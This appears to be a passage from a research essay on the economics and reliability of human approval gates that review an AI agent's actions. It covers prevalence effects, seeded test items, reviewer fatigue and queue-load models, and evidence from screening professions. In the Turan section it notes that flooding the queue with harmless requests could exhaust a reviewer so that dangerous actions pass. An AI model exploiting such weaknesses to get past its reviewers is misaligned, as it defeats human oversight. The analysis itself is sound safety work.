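Rarity causes misses in screening too. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage check. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. At the losses in the running example, the same rise in misses would add $4.60 to the cost of an action, minus any savings from fewer false alarms.

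Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect with a multiple-decision model. A searcher examines items one at a time and decides whether each looks enough like a target to report. If none does, the searcher decides when to stop looking. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before reporting an item and give up sooner. In their experiment, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, but d′ did not.

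Eye-tracking studies support both parts of the model. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and are less likely to recognise a target they look straight at. A reviewer checking changes to twelve files could similarly stop after the fourth file, or read the harmful line and let it pass. Stopping early also shortens the review, so review time falls just as the expected harm from errors rises.

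Some of these misses may be easier to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often answered "absent" too quickly and knew at once that they were wrong. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A short delay between approving an AI's action and executing it might let reviewers catch similar mistakes. However, Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the chance to correct an answer did not remove the prevalence effect in harder searches.

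*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of this research. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a condition where 1–30% of trials had a target with one where 40–60% did. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, with an average effect size of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The average change in d′ was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably.

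The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which often happens when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. We also can't add 1.80 to a reviewer's c, because the effect size depends on how much people varied within each study.

### How people learn that targets are rare

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people saw dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each one was blue. At first half of the dots came from the blue end of the range, then only 10% did. People who got feedback became stricter about what counted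 as blue, while those who got none became more lenient, and d′ barely changed in either case.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback see that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, so they answer "yes" less often. In their account, people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and they start to answer "yes" more.

Studies with medical images have found a weaker version of this pattern. Caruso and colleagues report that in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), rarity made both experts and novices stricter when they got feedback, but had no significant effect on either group without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, had similar results. It also found that people who had seen few targets and received feedback remained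 stricter in the next block.

So the size of the prevalence effect at an approval gate, and perhaps its direction, depends on the feedback reviewers get about their decisions. Someone whose legitimate request is blocked will probably complain the same day, while a harmful action might go unnoticed for months. A reviewer who hears mainly about false alarms has good reason to become more reluctant to reject.

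### When most reviewers miss the target

People can also learn that targets are rare by being told. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or healthy ones. The students got no feedback after practice, but before each block the experimenters told them what share of the images showed blasts. When the share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

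An organisation might respond by asking several people to judge each case and taking a majority vote. That works only if each person is right more than half the time. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a probability q of catching a harmful action. The chance that at least two catch it is:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

This is smaller than q whenever q is below one half. With q at 48.9%, a panel of three would miss 51.6% of targets and a panel of seven 52.4%. In Epping and colleagues' data, misses at 10% prevalence also increased with added votes. Extra votes reduced misses in every condition where the average student caught more than half of the blasts.

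The panel's misses are partly due to its voting rule. If any one of three independent reviewers could reject an action, the panel would miss only about 13% of harmful ones, though it would also raise more false alarms. Real reviewers are less independent than this assumes. Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe's group in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. Two-thirds of the images were there to be labelled, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The remaining third had known answers, and participants got feedback on these images and won prizes based on how they labelled them. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others. Some participants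 answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed about 35–40% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of healthy cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The images to be labelled were equally likely to show blasts in both groups, so the change came from the feedback images alone.

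The reason those images had this effect is less clear. Prizes depended on accuracy, and when only 20% of images are blasts, the most accurate strategy is to be reluctant to report one. Error rates in the middle of those ranges imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4, while the most accurate cut-off would have been about 0.9. With balanced feedback images, the most accurate cut-off would have been zero. Participants may have changed their expectations or just followed the incentives.

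The probability answers show more directly that the cut-off was at fault. Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities using their record on the feedback images, then averaged nine people's answers for each image. Among images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were in fact blasts, but a cut-off at 50% classed them all as healthy. So the researchers adjusted the averages as well:

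ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[r / (1 − r)] + β

Here r is the average probability and f is the corrected one. α and β come from the feedback images, whose answers are known. A positive β raises the estimates, which has about the same effect as lowering c. After this correction, the group missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Groups of nine that voted yes or no missed 28% of blasts.

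At those rates, an action in the running example would cost $6.45, including $4.50 for nine people's time. With one participant working alone, at the middle of the error ranges above, it would cost $8.62. Adjusting only the individual answers raised individual misses to 58%, so the correction to the group average was essential.

### What reluctance costs

When harm is rare, some reluctance to reject is rational. In the running example, a reviewer who wanted only to minimise mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally, would set c at 2.30. They would be right about 99% of the time but catch only 10% of harmful actions. The average cost per action would be $18.56, compared with $20 for no review at all. An organisation that scores its reviewers on accuracy encourages them to set c this high.

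A miss in the example costs 400 times as much as a false alarm, which is why the cheapest criterion, c*, is −0.70. The price of reluctance is the difference between what an action costs at the reviewer's actual c and what it would cost at c*:

excess cost = cost at c − cost at c*

For the reluctant reviewer with c = 1, that is $10.61 minus $3.28, or $7.33 per action. The next table shows how the calculation changes with the base rate. It keeps d′ at 2 and the losses at $2,000 and $5, and compares the cheapest cut-off with full probability matching:

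| Harmful actions | No review | Cheapest c | Cost at cheapest c | Matching c | Misses when matching | Cost when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200.00 | −1.90 | $4.54 | 0.72 | 39% | $78.31 |
| 1% | $20.00 | −0.70 | $3.28 | 1.46 | 68% | $14.11 |
| 0.1% | $2.00 | 0.46 | $1.45 | 2.13 | 87% | $2.25 |

Reviewers become more reluctant to reject as harmful actions become rarer, but that reluctance costs less because there are fewer harmful actions to miss. When one action in a thousand is harmful, even the reviewer whose errors cost least is somewhat reluctant to reject. At that rate, a reviewer who rejects actions as often as harmful ones occur costs more than having no reviewer.

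Matching is an extreme assumption. People usually move their cut-offs less than is optimal, as Landy reported, and *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) found the same in every condition it tested. This makes full matching less likely, but it also makes reviewers unlikely to become as quick to reject as a large L_M requires. In one experiment in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants made the most serious kind of error at least 25% of the time on average, even though they received admonishing feedback after each one.

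Hadjipanayi and colleagues (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, reduced the prevalence effect by offering more money for finding rare targets. In one experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people looking for cancers in mammograms missed fewer after reading about the medical importance of the task. In another, the experimenters falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate. Those people missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, with no significant change in d′. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference to people reading mammograms.

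### Adding test items to the queue

Airports instead make threats appear more often than passengers actually carry them. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into some X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. This is meant to make rejection feel less exceptional, though airports also use the results to measure performance. An approval gate could do the same by mixing planted harmful actions in with the real ones, provided the system stops the planted actions from running if the reviewer approves them.

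The evidence that rarity shifts the criterion comes mainly from Wolfe's group. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies the group tried in 2007, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. As Chen and Howe describe it, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, interspersed with ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. They missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, one with professional baggage screeners, found that bursts also raised d′.

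The effect of a burst of test items wears off within a few dozen trials, so test items must be added continually, and they must resemble the real targets. Adding water bottles as frequent targets did not help people find rare guns, although adding frequent tools did help them find a rare tool. Similarly, adding test bulk deletions to a queue might not make a reviewer much more willing to reject an action that leaks customer data.

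Chen and Howe asked people to look for simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of images. To test seeding, they raised the share to 44% by adding a steady supply of images with known tumours. They compared this with having two people read each image, which took about the same total effort. In the first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that a tumour was absent with seeding and 13.5 seconds without it. In the second, which used more realistic tumours, seeding increased both detections and false alarms. Discrimination was about the same under both systems, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

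Projected images can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport and found that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes could reject them quickly but remain reluctant to reject anything else.

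Raising the share of harmful actions from p to a target share t takes (t − p) / (1 − t) seeded test items per real action. Going from 1% to 44% takes 0.77 items per real action, which adds $0.38 of review time at $0.50 per item. If decisions on real actions also slow down as much as decisions did in Chen and Howe's first experiment, that adds another $0.34. The total is about $0.73 per real action (the two parts are rounded), before the cost of writing convincing test items.

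For the reluctant reviewer with c = 1, seeding would pay for itself if it lowered c by just 0.1. Bringing that reviewer to neutral would cut the cost of an action from $10.61 to $5.19, including the seeding and the extra false alarms. A reviewer who is already neutral has much less to gain, since moving to c* would save only $1.18 before the cost of seeding. With one harmful action in a thousand, seeding would still cost about $0.74 per real action, while moving a fully matching reviewer to the cheapest cut-off would save only $0.80.

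## The view that a reviewer has a limited capacity, so queue volume sets the price

According to the third view, a reviewer's accuracy depends on how many actions the system sends them. If two people each work eight hours on queues in which harmful actions are equally rare, a person who reviews 900 actions will make more errors per action than one who reviews 200. The escalation rate, the share of an AI system's actions that go to a person, then affects the error price as well as the time price.

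*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are expensive, states the limit as an inequality:

number of actions × time each review needs ≤ reviewer time available

The reviewer in the running example spends 30 seconds on each action, so 960 actions fill an eight-hour day. If the agent proposes 1,920, either half of them go unreviewed or each gets 15 seconds. Even below 960 actions, a higher volume might make reviews less accurate if each review tires the reviewer a little. Researchers have modelled both fatigue and time pressure.

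### A reviewer who tires with every case

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides which cases to answer itself and which to hand to a person. Most such systems treat the person as equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replaced that assumption with a curve that depends on n, the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up:

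accuracy = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)²

After n_peak cases it declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k × (n − n_mid)])

Here w_start, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest levels of accuracy, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% by the fifth case, drops to 85% by about the 38th and settles near 70%.

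Their system, FALCON, bases each decision on the case itself and on n. Handing a case to the person raises n by one, while having the machine answer it leaves n unchanged. Nothing lowers n until the next session, so a break would not help in this model. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the cases, such as 55% and 65%. During training, FALCON gets a point for every correct answer, whoever gives it, and receives a penalty that grows while the person's share is outside the limits.

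Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated people on four sets of images, ranging from everyday objects to colon tissue. They scored each system by its average accuracy across every division of the work between person and machine. FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points, depending on the dataset. They also tested different rates of fatigue on the everyday objects, with systems trained on the fatigue pattern they would face. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points with a person who barely tired, 3.8 with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. With the person who barely tired, dividing the work had no clear advantage over giving all of it to either the person or the machine.

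Zhang and colleagues based one test on a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They simulated this fall as a loss of accuracy, though it could mean that d′ dropped by 0.72 or that the criterion rose by 0.36.

### When every action goes to a person

Emre Turan applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to approval gates in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as an alarming deletion command that removes only replaceable files. A software filter gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions at or above a threshold went to the reviewer. Turan priced the filter's decisions on an arbitrary scale:

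| Turan's label | Run without review | Send to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

On this scale, running all 125 actions without review would give an average loss of 14.5 per action, and sending them all to a reviewer who never errs would give 0.6. Turan found that his filter's loss was lowest when it escalated almost everything.

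He then simulated a reviewer who tires:

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity)]

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far. Reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action, meaning any that Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, then loses two percentage points with each further review, reaching the floor of 20% at the 65th. Turan varied the filter's threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

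| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Fewer reviews catch more danger here because the filter's scores partly separate dangerous actions from safe ones. The actions it doesn't escalate are safer on average, and reviewing them would tire the reviewer before more dangerous ones arrived. If the filter chose at random, escalating everything would be best, since even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see. The order of the queue also matters. If dangerous actions had been spread evenly through it, the formula implies that full escalation at a capacity of 25 would let about 52% of them through, compared with the 57% Turan reports. Anyone able to flood the queue with harmless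 requests could also tire the reviewer and get more dangerous actions through.

The best rate of 64% shouldn't be applied to a real gate. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with 1% in the running example, and he chose the rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, which may not be the cheapest one. He also says that he assumed the reviewer's curve rather than fitting it to data from people. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer in the running example would reach the 20% floor after 33 minutes and miss 76% of harmful actions over a full shift. Radiologists read a hundred scans in a shift without their performance falling nearly that far.

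### Why a hurried reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar conclusion without any fatigue. In their model, a team checks AI outputs one at a time while the others wait. After r minutes of review, the chance that an output still contains an undetected error is:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before review, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of review would remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before. The same team has to repair the errors that review misses, so spending too little time on review can lengthen the queue.

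A reviewer can often guess how risky an output is from a quick look. Call that estimated chance of an error π, and let θ be the cost of one minute of the reviewer's time. If enough review can find every error, the expected cost of reviewing for r minutes is:

θ × r + π × L_M × e^(−κr)

The reviewer should stop when another minute costs as much as it saves, which happens when θ = κ × π × L_M × e^(−κr). Solving for r gives:

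r* = ln(κ × π × L_M / θ) / κ

If π is below θ / (κ × L_M), this is negative, and the best choice is not to review the output. If π is above that threshold, the reviewer keeps going until the remaining risk falls to the threshold. So when θ is higher, more outputs pass unchecked and more risk remains in the checked ones.

θ rises with congestion because a minute spent on one output delays everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that delay from a standard formula in queueing theory:

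average wait = λ × s / [2C × (C − λ × m)]

λ is the rate at which outputs arrive, m is the average human time each one takes, s is the average of that time squared, and C is the team's capacity. As λ × m approaches C, the wait grows without limit. The added delay from slightly longer reviews grows even faster, in proportion to 1 / (C − λ × m)². If longer reviews take a team from half busy to three-quarters busy and nothing else changes, θ quadruples.

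In the numerical example, risky outputs become more common while arrivals stay the same. The team goes from 50% to 62% busy, θ triples, and the chance of error needed to justify checking an output rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore checks less thoroughly even though the work has become more dangerous. This is a rational response to the queue, so adding a second reviewer would help but a rest break wouldn't.

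The formula can also be used to check the 30-second review time in the running example. If a 30-second review misses 16% of harmful actions, κ is about 3.7 per minute. At the reviewer's wage of $1 a minute, total cost would be lowest with a review of about 70 seconds, which would miss 1.4%. Thirty seconds is the right length only if a minute of the reviewer's time is worth about $12, mostly because of the delay to other work. These figures leave out false alarms and optimistically assume that more time would eventually expose every harmful action.

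When 1,920 actions arrive and the reviewer has time for only 960 full reviews, shorter reviews catch more harmful actions on the same curve. A reviewer who gives every action 15 seconds would miss 40% of the harmful ones, while one who gives a random half of them 30 seconds each would miss 58%. This follows from the diminishing returns to review time, but holds only if nobody can tell in advance which actions are riskier.

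### From accuracy to d′

All three models use assumed curves, and none separates d′ from the criterion. FALCON's curve gives accuracy, Turan's gives a detection rate, and Bartolucci and Vivo's gives the chance that an error survives review. Pricing both misses and false alarms requires another assumption.

For a neutral reviewer making a two-way decision, accuracy is enough. Both error rates are then Φ(−d′/2), so accuracy is Φ(d′/2) and:

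d′ = 2 × z(accuracy)

On the example curve from FALCON, the starting accuracy of 90% corresponds to a d′ of 2.56, 85% to 2.07 and the final 70% to 1.05. In the running example, an action would cost about $3 at the start of the session and $8 at the end.

FALCON's simulated people would fit this formula if they chose between two answers, because they are equally likely to err whichever answer is correct. But the benchmark's images belong to between 3 and 100 classes, and being right 70% of the time is much harder with 100 classes than with two.

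The formula is badly wrong when the reviewer isn't neutral. The reviewer with c at 2.30 was right about 99% of the time but caught only 10% of harmful actions. The formula would give this reviewer a d′ of about 4.7, but the actual value is 2.

Turan's reviewer can't be described in signal detection terms without a false-alarm rate, and choosing one requires assuming either that exhausted people stop looking or that they just get worse at telling bad actions from good ones.

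### The price of one more review

Suppose that a reviewer handles n actions in a shift, and let E(n) be the average error price at that volume. The total cost of the shift is n × [wage × time + E(n)]. Adding one more action of the same kind increases that total by:

price of one more review = wage × time + E(n) + n × E′(n)

E′(n) is the amount by which one more action raises the average error price. The first two terms are the cost of reviewing that action. The last term is easy to overlook because it is the cost of the extra mistakes on the other actions in the queue.

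Without review, an action with probability q of being harmful has an expected loss of q × L_M. The action is worth sending to the reviewer only if the full price of reviewing it is lower than that loss. For an action that is safer or riskier than average, the middle term should use that action's own q. Reviewing a safer action prevents less expected loss but takes up as much of the reviewer's capacity, so a system short of capacity should stop escalating the safest actions first.

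In the running example, suppose the agent proposes 960 actions a day, of which 9.6 are harmful on average. A filter sorts them into a riskier half with 95% of the harmful actions and a safer half with the other 5%. Suppose also that the neutral reviewer's d′ is 2.0 when reviewing 480 actions a day and 1.6 when reviewing all 960, the same 20% loss as in the earlier calculation for time on task. The table gives the cost per proposed action, including harm from actions nobody reviewed:

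| Policy | If volume has no effect on d′ | If d′ falls to 1.6 at full volume |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $4.46 | $5.79 |
| Review only the riskier half | $4.65 | $4.65 |

Reviewing everything costs less than reviewing half if volume has no effect. Otherwise, reviewing half costs less and is slightly safer, letting through 20.1% of harmful actions instead of 21.2%.

The reversal occurs because the extra reviews lead to more errors on the riskier actions. An action in the safer half has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, so leaving it unreviewed costs $2.00 on average. Reviewing it costs $1.98 in time and errors on that action. But reviewing the safer half also adds $1,096 in errors on the riskier half, or $2.28 for each of the 480 extra reviews. Each extra review therefore costs $4.26 in total, more than twice the $2.00 it saves.

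This conclusion depends heavily on the filter. If the safer half contained more than about 12% of the harmful actions, reviewing everything would be cheaper despite the loss of d′. Bartolucci and Vivo find a similar dependence when they study how much work to route through AI. If all tasks are alike, a mixture of AI-assisted and manual work never gives the shortest wait, and they expect mixtures to help only when tasks differ.

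*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of targeted escalation, in which people saw selected actions instead of all of them. Targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both policies had the same false-alarm rate, so the gain can't have come from people being more willing to reject actions.

### Slides, prescriptions and daily limits

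The best field evidence comes from cytology, where screeners look for abnormal cells in cervical smears. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) asked three screeners to work progressively faster over eight weeks. A computer selected 22 areas of each slide for them to examine, and they were supposed to check the whole slide if any area looked suspicious. Their average volume rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes.

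The share of slides the screeners called abnormal fell from 10.4% in the slow phase to 8.3% in the fast phase. Other screeners in the laboratory rechecked every slide and found that the share of abnormal slides missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. This rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), with only 11 misses in the slow phase and 21 in the fast one. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Depending on which are right, the abnormal share in the fast phase may have been between 8.3% and 9.7%, so the fall may have been smaller than reported.

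The screeners ran out of slides in the fast phase, so they screened for 6.7 hours a day instead of 7.3. Longer hours therefore can't explain why they found fewer abnormalities, which makes this study better evidence for a volume effect than most.

The screeners explained that they had raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal and had ignored subtle clues. Consistent with this, the share of their borderline slides that tested positive for high-risk human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. People who demand stronger evidence should report fewer borderline cases and be right about a larger share of them. So volume may have acted mainly on the criterion, which none of the three models represents. The screeners set themselves a quota, although Elsheikh and colleagues hadn't set one, and two used timers to keep up the pace.

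A second study, using a different imaging system, also asked three screeners to speed up, and Elsheikh describes its findings as similar. In a presentation to a US advisory committee, Elsheikh (2012) divided the research into three workload ranges. Below 60 slides a day, volume did not affect accuracy. Between 60 and 103, computer assistance consistently helped screeners find serious abnormalities, but above 103 it did not. Turan assumed roughly this shape, a flat stretch followed by a decline.

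Regulators have turned this idea into daily limits. US rules, as Roberson (2012) quotes them, allow at most 100 slides in 24 hours and forbid laboratories from using that figure as a performance target. Each screener also has a personal limit based on performance, which the laboratory must reassess at least every six months. Elsewhere, according to PathologyOutlines, the limits are 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and 25 to 50 in Italy. This range suggests that regulators haven't found an obvious point at which a screener's capacity runs out.

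US regulators can easily overstate capacity, as their limit for computer-assisted screening shows. They approved up to 200 slides a day, partly because one screener in a trial averaged 230. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that this screener worked only 4.5 hours a day and that the manufacturer scaled the figure up to eight hours. The scaled figure holds only if people can keep up the same pace and accuracy for nearly twice as long.

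Pharmacists who check medication orders have a job closer to an approval reviewer's, but the evidence on them is weaker. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* reports on 50 pharmacists at a Houston hospital who verified about 1.9 million orders. They made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders in a shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 and 11.11 above 400. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis on the same data, found the increase with workload statistically significant (p = 0.007).

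Most of that increase may come from having more orders to get wrong, a problem that also affected Hanna and colleagues' comparison of radiologists' shifts. If typical workloads in the three groups were 150, 300 and 500 orders, errors per order rose by about 60% from the first group to the second, then fell by about 20% in the third. The study also included only 92 errors, all from voluntary reports, which busy pharmacists may have been less likely to file.

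Malone, Abarca and Skrepnek (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, avoided part of this problem by measuring prescriptions per pharmacist hour. Community pharmacies with a higher hourly workload were more likely to dispense drugs that could interact dangerously. By contrast, *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* found no close relation between workload and error rate at a Chinese hospital, but the errors it counted were made by the prescribing doctors. The trainee radiologists in Ruutiainen and colleagues' study also made no more errors per scan on busier nights.

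### Learning the decline from the reviewer's record

An organisation could learn a curve from its own reviewers instead of choosing one. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained systems on sequences of a person's right and wrong answers, so that the systems could learn whatever pattern the answers followed. One version also used the person's latest known result when deciding whether to hand over the next case.

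For one experiment they used curves showing how three people's accuracy changed over a session of labelling photographs. Compared with a system that ignored time, the version with feedback raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The researchers then replayed the three people's actual answers, 200 from each, and the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than a simulation with an invented curve, but the people labelled the photographs in an ordinary session, with no system choosing which ones to send them.

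Most of the gain came from the learned timing. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points when the person followed the familiar pattern. Feedback mattered more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, improving performance by as much as 0.58 points. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely consults someone can't detect when that person has recovered, so it should occasionally send them a case to check.

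Their method removes the need to guess the shape of the decline, but it doesn't give the price of one more review. In their experiments, a person's accuracy depends on the position in the session, regardless of how many cases the system has sent. The system learns when to rely on someone, as it might if hours were what mattered, without weighing the effect of its own referrals. To estimate E′(n), an organisation would need to vary the volume deliberately, as Elsheikh and colleagues did, and compare error rates at different volumes over similar hours.

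Applying this view would also require knowing when reviewers were wrong. Unlike labelled photographs, which come with correct answers, an approval log doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking approvals per hour alongside the detection rate on seeded items. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without seeded items, the reviewer in the running example would see only about ten harmful actions in a full day, too few to show whether a busier day had lowered the detection rate.

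## The view that experienced reviewers at real work do not get worse

The first three views offer different explanations for why reviewers decline. The fourth is that they don't decline at all, at least when they are skilled professionals who set their own pace and know that a mistake could hurt someone. Hancock (2013) argued in *In search of vigilance* that the vigilance decrement may reflect people's capacity less than it reflects experiments that force them to keep monitoring. If so, a manager who schedules breaks to prevent a decline is spending money to prevent something that wouldn't happen anyway.

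### A million mammograms

The best evidence comes from breast screening in England. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, which 360 specialists had read in their ordinary work. About 1% of the women had cancer, the same base rate as in the running example. Screening found 8,761 of the cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years.

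The screening software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases a reader had examined since the last break. They counted any 20 minutes without a decision as a break. To recall a woman means to call her back for further tests, which corresponds to rejecting an action:

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
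| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The cancer detection rate did not change significantly over the 200 cases. Since most recalls are false alarms, the readers seemed to become faster and more accurate. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates is 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

Breaks partly undid the improvement. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break during the day, and the rate then fell both times.

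Differences between the women screened also do not seem to explain the fall in recalls. In about half of the batches, the two specialists who read each case worked in opposite orders. If recalls had fallen because, for example, the women at the front of each batch had more suspicious mammograms, they would have fallen in one order and risen in the other. They fell in both, at least over the 60 cases that the comparison covers.

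Another possibility is that the readers who work long sessions are quicker and recall fewer women from the start. They would supply most of the late cases, so the averages would fall even if no individual reader changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, so that the same sessions supplied both the early and the late cases. Recalls and reading times still fell, whichever minimum they chose.

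These checks don't account for readers' freedom to take a break when their concentration slipped, so the sessions that reached 200 cases may have been the ones in which the reader felt fresh. Such sessions were probably unusual, because the typical reader examined two batches a day with about 35 women in each. Even 200 cases take only two hours at the median of 36 seconds per case. The errors that Hanna and colleagues found among radiologists peaked after the tenth hour of a shift, far later than anything in the English data.

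### Reading the batch backwards

The mammograms came from a randomised trial designed to counteract the vigilance decrement. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial's protocol by Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), explains that both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both are least alert for the same women. If one reader works backwards, each woman's mammograms have a better chance of being checked by at least one alert reader. The researchers made the trial large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women.

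Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, found no gain in cancer detection from having readers work in opposite orders. Screening detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. We would expect this if readers don't get worse as they work.

However, the trial would probably have missed a modest decline in detection. An individual reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first case in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth. Readers working in opposite orders were therefore readiest to recall different women, and should have disagreed more often than readers working in the same order. But the disagreement rates were almost identical, at 3.43% of cases for opposite orders and 3.48% for the same order. Since reversing the order didn't reveal the change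 in recalls, it could easily have failed to reveal a change in detection.

### Longer sessions at an airport

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they must take a break or do another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested that limit over four months at an international airport in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). They randomly assigned screeners to work for the usual 20 minutes or for up to 60. The 19 screeners on short sessions caught 85.7% of the projected images of weapons and other threats, and the 22 on long sessions caught 85.5%.

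The comparison is limited because even the long sessions averaged only 35 minutes. Detection rates also varied among the 41 screeners, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the true difference could have been as large as four points. In the running example, a four-point drop in detection would cost $0.80 per action.

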